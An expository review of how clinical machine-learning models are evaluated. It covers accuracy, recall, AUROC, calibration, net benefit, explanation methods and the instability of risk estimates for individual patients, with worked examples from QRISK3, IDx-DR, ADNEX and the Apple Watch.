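# Evaluating machine learning in health care beyond accuracy and recall: explanation, interpretability and the individual patient

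## Clinical models, their usual scores and what counts as an explanation

Machine learning models in health care estimate something about a patient, such as the chance of a disease, from patterns in the data of many earlier patients. Developers usually judge them by scores averaged over a group, such as accuracy, the share of cases the model classifies correctly, or recall, the share of sick people it flags. A doctor treating one patient needs to know whether to trust the prediction for that patient. To help answer that, researchers go beyond the usual scores in two ways. Some attach an explanation to the prediction and then test whether the explanation is good. Others evaluate the model in finer detail to find out which patients it fails on and why.

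### Three systems

QRISK3 is a risk calculator that uses about twenty facts from a patient's record, including age, sex, smoking, blood pressure, cholesterol and existing diagnoses, to estimate the probability of cardiovascular disease within ten years. The doctor decides what to do with the estimate. Hippisley-Cox, Coupland and Brindle (2017), in *Development and validation of QRISK3 risk prediction algorithms*, fitted it to the records of 7.89 million patients at 981 general practices in England and tested it on 2.67 million patients at 328 other practices.

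IDx-DR is an image classifier for diabetic retinopathy, the retinal damage that causes much of the blindness among working-age adults in the United States. Clinic staff photograph the patient's eyes, and the software checks the image quality. Separate detectors then search for the typical lesions (tiny bulges in blood vessels, bleeding, fatty deposits), and another algorithm combines their outputs into a single result indicating whether the patient has more than mild disease. No doctor reads the photographs. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues tested the system at ten primary care sites (*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, 2018). Partly because of their results, the US Food and Drug Administration authorized it as the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any field of medicine.

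The wearable is the Apple Watch, which since 2025 has been able to warn its owner of possible high blood pressure. According to Apple (2025), an optical sensor records the pulse, not blood pressure, for 60 seconds about every two hours. A neural network turns each recording into numerical features, and simpler models score those features for risk. The watch averages the scores over 30 days and notifies the owner if the average passes a fixed limit.

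### From four counts to the usual scores

Once a system flags some people and not others, everyone falls into one of four groups. These are the counts for IDx-DR among the 819 participants whom the trial could fully analyze, with an expert reading centre's grading as the truth:

| | Has the disease | Does not have it |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 173 true positives (TP) | 65 false positives (FP) |
| Not flagged | 25 false negatives (FN) | 556 true negatives (TN) |

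A model that outputs probabilities needs a decision threshold before anyone can draw up such a table. The threshold is the risk estimate at or above which the doctor acts. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) works through the example of ADNEX, which estimates before surgery the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its users often set the threshold at 10%, which means they accept up to nine unnecessarily extensive operations for each cancer that gets the extensive operation it needs. In a test on 894 women, that threshold gave 414 true positives, 164 false positives, 20 false negatives and 296 true negatives. The corresponding counts in Apple's validation study were 241, 99, 344 and 1,179.

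Four common scores are simple fractions of these counts.

| Score | Meaning | Formula | IDx-DR | Apple Watch | ADNEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all cases classified correctly | (TP + TN) / all | 89% | 76% | 79% |
| Recall (sensitivity) | Share of people with the condition whom the model flags | TP / (TP + FN) | 87% | 41% | 95% |
| Specificity | Share of people without the condition whom the model does not flag | TN / (TN + FP) | 90% | 92% | 64% |
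| Precision (positive predictive value) | Share of flagged people who have the condition | TP / (TP + FP) | 73% | 71% | 72% |

In all three studies, about seven in ten positive results were correct, but recall ranged from 41% to 95%. Of the participants whom the Apple Watch did not notify, 23% had high blood pressure, compared with 31% of the whole group, so not being notified is weak reassurance. Apple chose its threshold to keep false alarms rare, and it reminds users during set-up that not everyone with the condition will receive a notification.

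Precision also depends on who took part. Abràmoff and colleagues recruited some participants specifically to raise the number of cases. Among the 500 who joined without that targeting, 97 had the disease. With the same recall and specificity, precision in this group would be about 67%.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. The curve plots recall against one minus specificity at every possible threshold. In 1982 Hanley and McNeil, in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, showed that the area beneath it has a plain meaning: it is the probability that a random patient with the condition gets a higher risk estimate than a random patient without it. To compute it, pair every patient who has the condition with every patient who does not, and count the pairs that the model ranks correctly:

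$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{N_+ N_-}\sum_{i=1}^{N_+}\sum_{j=1}^{N_-} I(p_i > p_j)$$

Here $N_+$ and $N_-$ are the numbers of patients with and without the condition, $p_i$ and $p_j$ are their risk estimates, and $I$ equals 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. The ADNEX test included 434 women with a malignant tumour and 460 with a benign one, which makes 199,640 pairs. The model ranked 91% of them correctly, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

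Small differences in AUROC can be hard to translate into anything a patient would notice. *Development and validation of a new algorithm for improved cardiovascular risk prediction* reports a C statistic (the counterpart of AUROC for events that unfold over time) of 0.835 in women for QR4, against 0.831 for its predecessor, QRISK3. QR4 therefore ranks four more pairs of women correctly in every thousand. AUROC depends only on the order of the risk estimates, so it does not measure calibration (the agreement between those estimates and observed frequencies) or net benefit (which weighs true positives against false ones).

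The same counts are more informative when evaluators split them by subgroup. Apple's recall was 54% for the more severe stage of high blood pressure and 30% for the milder one, and it was lower in people under 60 and in those with a body mass index under 30. More than half of the false alarms (53 of 99) came from the 308 participants whose pressure was raised but still below the limit for the diagnosis. Abràmoff and colleagues found that IDx-DR correctly gave negative results to a larger share of healthy people over 65 than of younger ones. They suggest that this is because younger people often have a highly reflective membrane on the retina, whose shine the software can misclassify as fatty deposits. This explanation could give a doctor reason to look twice at a positive result in a young patient, but the trial measured only the difference between age groups and did not test the cause.

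### Interpretable models and post-hoc explanations

An interpretable model is one whose own rules or terms a person can read and check. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes such models as constrained in form. For example, the designer may allow only a handful of variables or require that the estimate never falls as a certain variable rises. *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek, 2020) lists sparse regression equations, rule lists and decision trees as the usual candidates. It adds that these types of model are not always easy to understand, since a deep decision tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network, and much depends on whether a person can understand the inputs.

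A post-hoc explanation is an account of a prediction that a separate method produces after training. Many such methods change the model's inputs and record how the output changes, without examining the model's internal workings. Rudin points out that an explanation simpler than the model, however refined, must differ from it somewhere, because one that matched it everywhere could replace it. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what drives the output, and it must be tested separately. Developers accept the risk of an unfaithful explanation because complex models sometimes predict better, though Rudin disputes that they often do so on ordinary tabular records.

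QRISK3 is a regression model with named medical inputs, so a reader with enough time could trace an estimate through it. Other systems are harder to classify as interpretable or not. IDx-DR combines detectors for lesions that any eye doctor would recognize, but most of those detectors are neural networks. The watch's final scoring step is linear, the textbook form of an interpretable model, but the features it adds up come from a neural network and have no medical names, so a cardiologist would learn very little from reading the weights.

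### One prediction, three explanations

A hypothetical 58-year-old man has a systolic blood pressure of 150 and takes regular medication. A model estimates his ten-year risk of heart disease at 15%, and his doctor offers treatment at 12% or above.

An attribution gives each input a share of the prediction. In *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026) give an example in which the average patient's risk is 10%. One patient's age adds 2 points, his blood pressure adds 4 and his medication subtracts 1, so his predicted risk is 15%. The example uses SHAP, a method from game theory that averages each input's effect over all combinations of the other inputs. For an image, the shares form a saliency map, which is a heat map of the regions that most affected the prediction. Attributions are the most common type of explanation. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred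 Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) counted 58 studies that showed users some form of feature importance, 14 that showed examples and 8 that showed counterfactuals.

A counterfactual explanation states what change in the input would have changed the prediction. For this man, it might say that the estimate would have been below 12% if his systolic pressure had been 135 instead of 150. Everything else about him stays fixed, whereas SHAP averages over other combinations of inputs, so the 4 points in the attribution do not show how far his estimate would drop if his pressure were normal. Counterfactuals tend to be short. For the Framingham score, an older heart risk calculator, *Enhancing Framingham Cardiovascular Risk Score Transparency through Logic-Based XAI* (2026) found that changing one or two features was enough to alter the risk class in 82% of cases. Explanations of why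 a patient was in their existing class were longer, and nearly 77% of them cited five or more features.

An explanation by similar cases would show the doctor earlier patients, such as five men of about the patient's age and blood pressure, one of whom had a heart attack within ten years. Rubegni and colleagues (2024), in *Designing for Complementarity*, built a prototype of this kind for thyroid disease. After the clinician picks a hypothesis, the tool shows three similar records for each possible diagnosis beside an attribution chart. Doctors are familiar with this kind of reasoning, but its value depends on how similarity is measured. *Clinicians' Voice* (Röber, Goedhart and Birbil, 2024) recounts earlier interviews about explanations with ten clinicians, from which Tonekaboni and colleagues concluded that examples helped less than attributions, partly because patients who look alike can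 have very different outcomes.

All of these explanations describe the model. If the counterfactual involves blood pressure, a lower reading would have lowered the model's estimate of the man's risk. The explanation cannot show whether treatment would lower his actual risk, which is a medical question.

### Three levels of evaluation

The standard account of how to judge these explanations comes from the computer scientists Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. They define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in understandable terms to a human, and they argue that it is needed when developers cannot fully specify their goals. Their medical example is a system that optimizes cholesterol control but ignores whether patients will keep taking the drug. No score computed from cholesterol values would reveal the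 omission, but a doctor who could see the system's reasons might notice it. They sort evaluations of interpretability into three levels.

**Application-grounded evaluation** tests a system with real users doing the real task. Doctors diagnose patients with the system's help, and researchers measure whether its explanations lead to better results, such as more errors caught. Doshi-Velez and Kim want a demanding baseline, namely how much explanations written by a human colleague help with the same task. This level of evaluation gives the strongest evidence but is the most expensive, since it takes specialists' time.

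**Human-grounded evaluation** uses simpler tasks that lay people can do. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from the explanation and the inputs, or work out which change to the input would produce a different output. A prediction counts as correct if it matches the model's output, even if the model is wrong about the patient. Such experiments can test general questions, such as which kind of explanation people understand under time pressure, but they cannot show that an explanation will help a cardiologist treat patients better.

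**Functionally grounded evaluation** involves no human participants. The researcher computes a formal stand-in for quality, such as the number of features an explanation uses. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the type of model. They say it may also suit immature methods or cases where experiments on people would be unethical.

Markus and colleagues want computed measures for a first, objective comparison of methods. They accept that trials with end users provide the strongest evidence, but note that the results depend on who takes part. They found no computed measure for explanations by example, which in their scheme include counterfactuals. They have a point about cost, since nobody can convene a panel of cardiologists for every version of a method. But a computed measure is only as useful as its link to something that matters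 in the clinic. The Framingham counterfactuals would score very well on brevity, but that wouldn't show whether a doctor who reads them is more likely to spot a wrong estimate.

In practice, many researchers skip all three levels. Röber and colleagues cite a review of 512 articles on explainable AI. Almost 60% of the articles contained no evaluation of the explanations, and 8% contained a qualitative evaluation with experts in the field. In another review of more than 300 papers, researchers had tested the explanations with users in one in five.

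## What accuracy, recall and AUROC leave out

Suppose that 10,000 people take a test for a disease that 1% of them have, and that the test's recall and specificity are both 90%. Of the 100 people who are ill, the test flags 90 and misses 10. Of the 9,900 who are healthy, it clears 8,910 and wrongly flags 990. Only 90 of the 1,080 positive results are correct, so precision is about 8%. Accuracy is (90 + 8,910) / 10,000, or 90%.

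If we replaced the test with a program that outputs "healthy" for everyone, it would correctly classify all 9,900 healthy people and have an accuracy of 99%, but it would detect none of the people who are ill.

IDx-DR had almost the same recall and specificity, but its precision was 73%, because about a quarter of the trial's participants had the disease. Recall and specificity do not reflect how common a disease is. The essay *In Machine Learning Predictions for Health Care the Confusion Matrix* (2018) points out that both measures start from people whose true condition is already known, whereas a doctor starts from the result and wants to know the condition.

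The test in the example is still informative, because a positive result raises a person's chance of being ill from 1% to 8% and a negative result lowers it to about 0.1%. Whether 8% justifies a biopsy depends on how bad a needless biopsy is compared with a missed case. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) shows that accuracy gives both errors equal weight. In prostate cancer screening, one of the paper's examples, a missed cancer can mean death and a false alarm can lead to treatment that causes erectile dysfunction. Flores, Schiff and colleagues also used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three machine learning conferences held in 2024. Accuracy was the most common score at two of them, and AUROC at the one devoted to health.

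### Proper measures

A measure is proper if, on average over many samples, no model can score better than one that outputs the true probabilities. Accuracy fails this condition unless doctors act at a threshold of exactly 50%, which they rarely do. Suppose a patient's true risk is 20% and doctors act at 10%. A model that outputs 20% flags her, and has a 20% chance of counting as correct. A model that wrongly outputs 5% does not flag her, and has an 80% chance of counting as correct, so it has the better expected accuracy. The same is true for every patient whose true risk is between 10% and 50%.

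F1, a popular alternative for rare conditions, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, or 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN). It leaves out true negatives, and its value changes if someone swaps the labels "ill" and "healthy".

Van Calster and colleagues measured the problem in a simulation where they knew every true probability. They generated 2,000 datasets of 1,000 people, about 30% of whom had the condition, and set the threshold at 10%. The true probabilities gave an accuracy of 41% and an F1 of 0.50. When the researchers divided every probability below 50% by ten and pushed the rest close to 100%, accuracy rose to 74%. A similar distortion around 30% raised F1 to 0.56. A developer who used accuracy to choose between the true and distorted probabilities would pick the distorted ones, which give a patient with a 45% risk an estimate of 4.5%.

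The final version of this guidance, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models*, appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health* in December 2025. It assesses 32 measures in five domains against two criteria. A measure should be proper, and it should either describe purely statistical performance or correctly account for the harm of each type of error. Seventeen measures meet both criteria, fourteen meet one, and F1 meets neither.

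| Domain | Question | Measures | Meet both conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Do people with the condition get higher estimates than people without it? | 3 | 1 (AUROC) |
| Calibration | Do the estimates match observed frequencies? | 6 | 6 |
| Overall performance | How close are the estimates to the actual outcomes, coded 0 or 1? | 9 | 7 |
| Classification | Does the threshold put people in the right class? | 11 | 0 |
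| Clinical utility | Do the classifications lead to better decisions? | 3 | 3 |

Accuracy, recall, specificity and precision are all in the classification row. Recall alone is especially easy to inflate, because a model that flags everyone scores 100%. Van Calster and colleagues call four reports essential: AUROC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of the risk estimates drawn separately for people with and without the condition. They accept recall with specificity, or precision with negative predictive value, only as descriptive additions to those four.

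Andrew Vickers, one of the authors, introduced decision curves with Elena Elkin in 2006, so the group is not neutral about net benefit. But the argument about proper measures does not depend on that preference, and anyone can rerun the simulation.

### Calibration

AUROC meets both conditions but uses only the order of the estimates. Van Calster and colleagues illustrate this with ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, whose AUROC was 0.91. If every estimate were divided by 100, a woman at 90% would get 0.9%. The women would stay in the same order, so the AUROC would not change, but none would reach the 10% threshold and all would get the conservative operation.

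Calibration concerns the estimated risks themselves. In *Calibration*, Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) distinguish four levels, each stricter than the last. Mean calibration requires only that the average estimate equals the overall rate of disease. ADNEX did not achieve this in the test, where there were 23% more malignant tumours than the total it predicted. Weak calibration also requires the estimates to have the right spread, which evaluators check with the calibration slope. A slope below 1 means the estimates are too extreme, too high for people at high risk and too low for people at low risk. ADNEX had a slope of 0.93, which is about right.

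Moderate calibration, which is what most people mean by calibration, requires that among patients with an estimated risk of 10%, for example, 10 in 100 have the disease. A calibration plot checks this by showing observed proportions against estimates, and the curve for a well-calibrated model stays close to the diagonal. The curve for ADNEX lay almost entirely above the diagonal, so the model generally underestimated risk. One suggested minimum for a precise curve is 200 patients with the condition and 200 without. Strong calibration requires agreement for every possible combination of inputs, which the researchers call utopic.

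Poor calibration changes who gets treated. A study of two million British patients compared QRISK2, the predecessor of QRISK3, with a version of the older Framingham score. Their AUROCs were nearly equal, at 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for the Framingham version, but QRISK2 was well calibrated and the Framingham version overestimated risk. At the 20% threshold then in use, choosing the Framingham version for its higher AUROC would have nearly doubled the number of men aged 35 to 74 selected for treatment, from 110 to 206 per 1,000.

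Models often become miscalibrated when they are used in a new setting. Researchers developed a model to estimate the risk of obstructed coronary arteries using data from 5,677 patients at 18 European and American centres, where 31% had the disease. Among 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, the model overestimated the risk, even though the disease was more common there (44%), and its estimates were too extreme (calibration slope 0.63). Other causes of miscalibration are differences in measuring equipment between hospitals and overfitting, where a model learns random noise in its training data.

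Good calibration is not enough either. In the opening example, a model that gave all 10,000 people a 1% probability of being ill would be calibrated in the moderate sense, since 1% of them are ill, but it would not help decide whom to examine.

Evaluators can often repair calibration by refitting the relation between estimates and outcomes on local data. When Van Calster and colleagues did this for ADNEX, the calibration curve moved close to the diagonal, and AUROC stayed the same because the women's ranking by estimated risk had not changed. But accuracy at the 10% threshold fell from 79% to 69%, and F1 fell from 0.82 to 0.76. Evaluators have to put a value on the errors to judge whether the recalibrated model was worse for patients.

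### Net benefit and decision curves

One model can also discriminate better than another but be less well calibrated. *Decision curve analysis* cites a comparison of two prostate cancer models in which the one with the higher AUROC (0.67 against 0.61) was somewhat miscalibrated. A urologist couldn't tell which one to use from AUROC and calibration alone.

Net benefit combines them by way of the decision threshold. Let $B$ be the benefit of acting on a patient who has the disease, and $H$ the harm of acting on one who does not. If a patient's risk is $p$, acting brings an expected gain of $pB - (1-p)H$. A doctor whose threshold is $t$ acts above it and holds back below it, so at exactly $p = t$ the gain must be zero. That fixes the relative harm of the two errors:

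$$\frac{H}{B} = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

A threshold of 10% puts the harm of an unnecessary intervention at one ninth of the benefit of a needed one. In *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, the example is a man who would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more, and who therefore regards a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Count each true positive as one, subtract $t/(1-t)$ for each false positive, divide by the number of patients $n$, and the result is net benefit:

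$$\text{Net benefit} = \frac{TP}{n} - \frac{FP}{n}\cdot\frac{t}{1-t}$$

With 414 true positives and 164 false positives among 894 women, ADNEX has a net benefit of 0.463 − 0.183 × 1/9, or 0.443, at the 10% threshold. This is equivalent to finding 44 malignant tumours per 100 women with no unnecessary extensive operations. For comparison, surgeons without a model could operate extensively on nobody, which has a net benefit of zero, or on everybody, which gives 434 true positives and 460 false positives, for a net benefit of 0.428.

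The model's advantage over operating extensively on everyone is therefore 0.014, which looks small beside an AUROC of 0.91. Half of these women had cancer, so at a threshold of 10% extensive surgery for all is already a sensible policy. Multiplying the difference by nine gives about 13 fewer unnecessary extensive operations per 100 women, with no additional cancers missed. Surgeons may well find that reduction worthwhile, but it cannot be calculated from the AUROC.

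The same arithmetic explains the recalibrated model's results. Its higher estimates put more women over the threshold, including about 13 more with cancer and about 105 more without. That is a net increase of about 92 errors, which lowers accuracy. But the model adds only about eight false positives for each extra cancer, and at this threshold up to nine are acceptable. Net benefit therefore rises slightly, from 0.443 to 0.444, so the two versions are about equally good for patients.

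In the example of the 10,000 people, the test has a higher net benefit than acting on everyone or on no one when the threshold is between about 0.11% (the chance of illness after a negative result) and 8.3% (the chance after a positive result). The program that outputs "healthy" for everyone has a net benefit of zero at every threshold.

Doctors and patients disagree about thresholds, so evaluators plot a decision curve, which shows net benefit over a range of them. Clinicians from several countries gave thresholds for ADNEX from 5%, which allows 19 false positives per true positive, to 40%, which allows three for every two. The model did better than both default policies across this range. A decision curve can also show when a model should not be used. In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) describe a hypothetical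 study of men with a raised result on a prostate blood test, 10% of whom have high-grade cancer. Using the prediction model is the best policy except at thresholds below 2% or 3%. A man with a threshold that low is so worried about cancer that he should go straight to a biopsy. They add that decision curves are a research tool and are not meant to be consulted during a patient's appointment.

Some evaluators prefer a single number to a curve. One such number is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the estimated probability and the outcome. It is strictly proper, meaning that only the true probabilities achieve the best expected score. Flores and colleagues describe it as an average of the losses from wrong decisions over every threshold from 0 to 100%. Supporters of decision curves had already objected that this range includes thresholds no doctor would use. Flores and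 colleagues propose averaging only over a plausible range, such as 5% to 20%.

### The dispute over precision-recall curves

Many researchers consider AUROC misleading for rare conditions and recommend the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall at every threshold. The area under this curve is called AUPRC, and average precision is a common approximation of it. In *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) illustrate the problem with two sets of 20 people, one with ten people who have the condition and the other with five. Recall, specificity and accuracy are 0.6 in both sets, but precision drops from 0.6 in the first to 0.33 in the second.

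This view is common in current medical work. *Comprehensive language-image pre-training for 3D medical image understanding* (2025) uses AUPRC to select its classifier because many abnormalities are rare. *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) reports average precision as well as AUROC, because a model with a high AUROC can still have low precision among the patients it ranks highest.

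In *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) reply that the precision-recall curve mixes the skill of the model with the frequency of the condition. They simulated classifiers of fixed skill on 10,000 cases, of which 1%, 10% or 50% were positive. AUROC stayed constant while AUPRC changed drastically, and subtracting the frequency from AUPRC or dividing AUPRC by it did not correct this. A hospital therefore cannot compare its AUPRC with one from a hospital where the disease is more common. For those who care most about the top of the ranking, Richardson and colleagues suggest measuring only the part of the area under the ROC curve where few healthy people are flagged. Van Calster and colleagues also reject this measure, because the tolerable number of false alarms depends on how common the disease is.

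A more basic objection comes from McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*. They rewrite both areas in a common form:

$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - \mathbb{E}\big[\text{FPR}(t)\big]$$

$$\text{AUPRC} = 1 - P(\text{healthy})\;\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\text{FPR}(t)}{P(\text{estimate} > t)}\right]$$

Here $t$ takes the value of each ill person's risk estimate in turn, FPR(t) is the share of healthy people whose estimate is above $t$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the ill people. AUPRC divides each term by the share of all people whose estimate is above $t$, which is small near the top of the ranking, so mistakes there get the most weight. This suits a laboratory that can test only its most promising drug candidates. In cancer screening, the serious mistake is to rank an ill person near the bottom, and AUPRC gives that mistake the least weight,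 however rare the cancer is.

The weighting can also favour one group of patients over another. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups in which 5% and 1% of people had the condition, and repeatedly adjusted the ranking to improve either AUROC or AUPRC. Improving AUROC helped both groups about equally. Improving AUPRC mainly helped the group with more cases, and in the more realistic version of the experiment the ranking within the other group got worse. On four real datasets the effect was milder, and the results were mixed where the groups had similar rates. McDermott and colleagues also found 424 papers asserting that AUPRC is better for rare conditions, 167 of them without a citation.

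Saito and Rehmsmeier are right that evaluations need to report how many positive results will be false in the population where the model will be used. But their own example does this with precision at one threshold, without using the area under a curve. Precision at the threshold doctors will use, together with net benefit, is more useful in practice than the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which averages over thresholds that nobody would choose. AUPRC also depends on how common the disease is, so it is a poor guide to how well a model ranks patients.

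### Groups and single patients

All four of the essential reports describe groups of people. ADNEX's precision of 72% covers all 578 women it flagged, from those just over the threshold to those who almost certainly had cancer. Calibration is assessed among people with similar estimates, who may have little else in common. If 200 people have an estimated risk of 10%, half could have a true risk of 5% and half a true risk of 15%, and the calibration plot would still look perfect. At a threshold of 10%, the model would flag all 200, including the 100 with a true risk of 5%, whom a doctor with better information would not flag.

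Evaluators can draw a separate plot for each subgroup, as Van Calster and colleagues did for women before and after menopause. But with further splits, the groups become too small to evaluate long before they are as specific as a patient's own record. Two models can therefore do equally well on all four reports and still put the same woman on opposite sides of the threshold.

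## How far a prediction can be relied on for one patient

A hypothetical 45-year-old woman has a suspicious ovarian tumour. Among women her age with such a tumour, 20% have cancer. Among those whose tumour also looks like hers on ultrasound, 8% do. Among those who also share her blood level of CA125, a protein that ovarian cancers often release, 14% do. All three figures can be correct, but a surgeon who uses a 10% threshold for extensive surgery would choose the conservative operation based on the 8% figure and the extensive one based on either of the others.

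A patient belongs to endlessly many groups, each with its own rate of disease, and the data can't determine which group's rate is her risk. This is called the reference class problem. Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues conclude in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (2025) that truly individual risks do not exist. Developers choose the group when they choose a model's inputs, and the model's estimate applies to everyone with the same input values. Adding inputs makes that group more like the patient but leaves fewer earlier patients for estimating its rate.

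### Chance and ignorance

Two women with identical inputs can have different outcomes, and even the best possible model could not tell them apart. Statisticians call this chance aleatoric uncertainty. An estimate of 14% already accounts for it, so it is not necessarily wrong if the woman turns out to be healthy. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance about what the best possible model would output for her. Barreñada and colleagues divide epistemic uncertainty into three kinds.

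| Kind | Source | Example | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimation uncertainty | The model learned from a limited sample | Another 400 patients from the same hospital would give slightly different coefficients | More patients |
| Model uncertainty | Nobody knows the best way to build the model | One developer picks regression, another a random forest | Better agreement on good practice |
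| Applicability uncertainty | Measurements and populations differ | Another hospital measures tumours differently or sees sicker women | Standard definitions, studies at several centres, local updating |

Developers can measure estimation uncertainty by bootstrapping, which *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) recommends for almost any type of model. The developer draws a random sample from the training data with replacement, rebuilds the model from scratch, and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times. The spread of a patient's estimates across the rebuilt models gives that patient's uncertainty interval. Riley and colleagues did this for a model predicting death within 30 days of a heart attack, using data from GUSTO-I, a large trial of clot-dissolving drugs. When they used only 500 of the trial's patients, one person had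 an estimated risk of 24% and a 95% interval from about 8% to 58%. The model they built on all 40,830 patients was far more stable.

Such intervals don't account for variation in the developer's choices or the population. To measure how much uncertainty this leaves out, Barreñada and colleagues trained 59,400 versions of an ovarian cancer model and applied each one to the same 100 women.

### The ovarian cancer experiment

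The researchers started with data on 1,122 women who had surgery in Leuven, Belgium, and set aside 100 of them as the test group. They used the rest to generate a synthetic population of 100,000, from which they could draw large training samples. Their preferred model was a logistic regression on age, CA125 and four ultrasound features of the tumour.

They then varied how the model was built, making choices that a reasonable team might make. They used 33 approaches to modelling, including random forests and boosted trees, 6 approaches to defining measurements and filling in missing values, and training data from 3 hospitals (Leuven, Rome and Malmö), which makes 594 combinations. They trained a model with each combination on 100 random samples of 400 patients, 100 of 2,000 and 100 of 10,000.

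For each of the 100 women, they recorded the range that contained the middle 95% of her estimates. They also recorded decision uncertainty, the share of models that disagreed with the majority about whether her risk reached 10%. It can be at most 50%. These are the averages over the 100 women:

| Training patients | 95% range, resampling alone | 95% range, all sources | Decision uncertainty, resampling alone | Decision uncertainty, all sources |
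|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 6% | 12% |
| 2,000 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 2% | 11% |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.39 | 1% | 11% |

Mean AUROC was 0.92 or 0.93 throughout, but the estimates for individual women varied widely. Even with 400 patients, more than the 359 that a standard formula requires for the preferred model, resampling alone spread the average woman's estimates over 22 percentage points. More data almost eliminated estimation uncertainty but did little to reduce other sources of uncertainty, so with 10,000 training patients a conventional interval would show only about a tenth of the full spread. For one woman, the estimates covered nearly the whole scale from 0 to 1.

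Some of the 59,400 models were poor. With 10,000 training patients, AUROC ranged from 0.83 to 0.98, and some models had negative clinical utility, meaning that surgeons would have done better without them. Part of the 0.39 therefore comes from models that a careful evaluator would reject. The disease was also common in this group (37% of the tumours were malignant), which allows wider ranges than a rare disease would. However, every model used the same six inputs, so the experiment left out the reference class problem. Barreñada and colleagues think that on balance they underestimated the uncertainty.

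### Same patients, different methods

The choice of method can be enough to move a patient across a threshold. Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, studied 6,087 people with leg symptoms that suggested deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot in a deep vein. Ultrasound confirmed a clot in 19%. The researchers built five models from the same six inputs, and the AUROCs ranged from 0.81 to 0.84. They used a threshold of 2%, because a missed clot can travel to the lungs and kill. These were the estimates for the patient with the number 195:

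| Method | Estimated risk | At or above 2%? |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 10% | Yes |
| Ridge regression | 2.8% | Yes |
| Neural network | 1.2% | No |
| Ordinary logistic regression | 1.1% | No |
| Random forest | 0% | No |

Yusufujiang and colleagues tested the models on the same data they had used to build them, so the AUROCs may be too high, and the study does not show how much the models would disagree about new patients.

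Differences in calibration explain part of the disagreement. At a threshold of 2%, ridge regression and the support vector machine flagged all 6,087 people, so they could not have cleared patient 195 or anyone else. The reported recall and specificity imply that ordinary logistic regression cleared about 1,550 people and the neural network about 3,900, although ridge regression, ordinary regression and the network all had an AUROC of 0.84. About 5% of the people the network cleared had a clot, even though its estimate for each of them was below 2%. The researchers judged the network well calibrated overall, but it evidently was not at the threshold, which determines who is cleared.

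Even a smaller choice, such as the score used to tune an algorithm, can change a patient's prediction. Developers usually try many settings of an algorithm and keep those that give the best score. In *Loss function influence on hyperparameter optimization for observational healthcare prediction models*, Vereijken, Reps and colleagues (2026) changed only that score, testing 15 options with four algorithms and three prediction tasks in Dutch general practice records. Among the gradient boosting models for colorectal cancer, one patient's predicted risk ranged from 1.5% to 51%. Pairs of models usually classified more than 70% of patients the same way, but in the lung cancer task 70% agreement would leave about 13,000 of 43,342 people with different classifications.

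In *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making*, Pate, Emsley and colleagues (2019) estimated that 3.8 million people in England could be wrongly classified as needing statins, depending on which heart disease risk model was used. Most of that figure depended on whether the model included the long-term trend in how often cardiovascular disease occurs. The usual population-level scores did not reveal the problem.

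### Measuring instability by retraining

A developer who changes nothing at all can still get a different model. Training a neural network usually starts from random weights and processes the data in random order, both of which depend on a number called the seed. Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, propose two measures of the effect on a single patient. The developer trains the model $B$ times, checks that all versions perform about equally well, and collects the patient's $B$ risk estimates in a list $\hat{P}_i$. The empirical prediction interval width is the distance between the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of that list:

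$$\text{ePIW}_i = Q_{0.975}(\hat{P}_i) - Q_{0.025}(\hat{P}_i)$$

The empirical decision flip rate is the share of all pairs of versions that lead to different decisions at the threshold $t$:

$$\text{eDFR}_i(t) = \frac{2}{B(B-1)}\sum_{b<b'} I\big(d_i^{(b)} \neq d_i^{(b')}\big)$$

Here $d_i^{(b)}$ is 1 if version $b$ puts the patient at or above the threshold and 0 if it does not.

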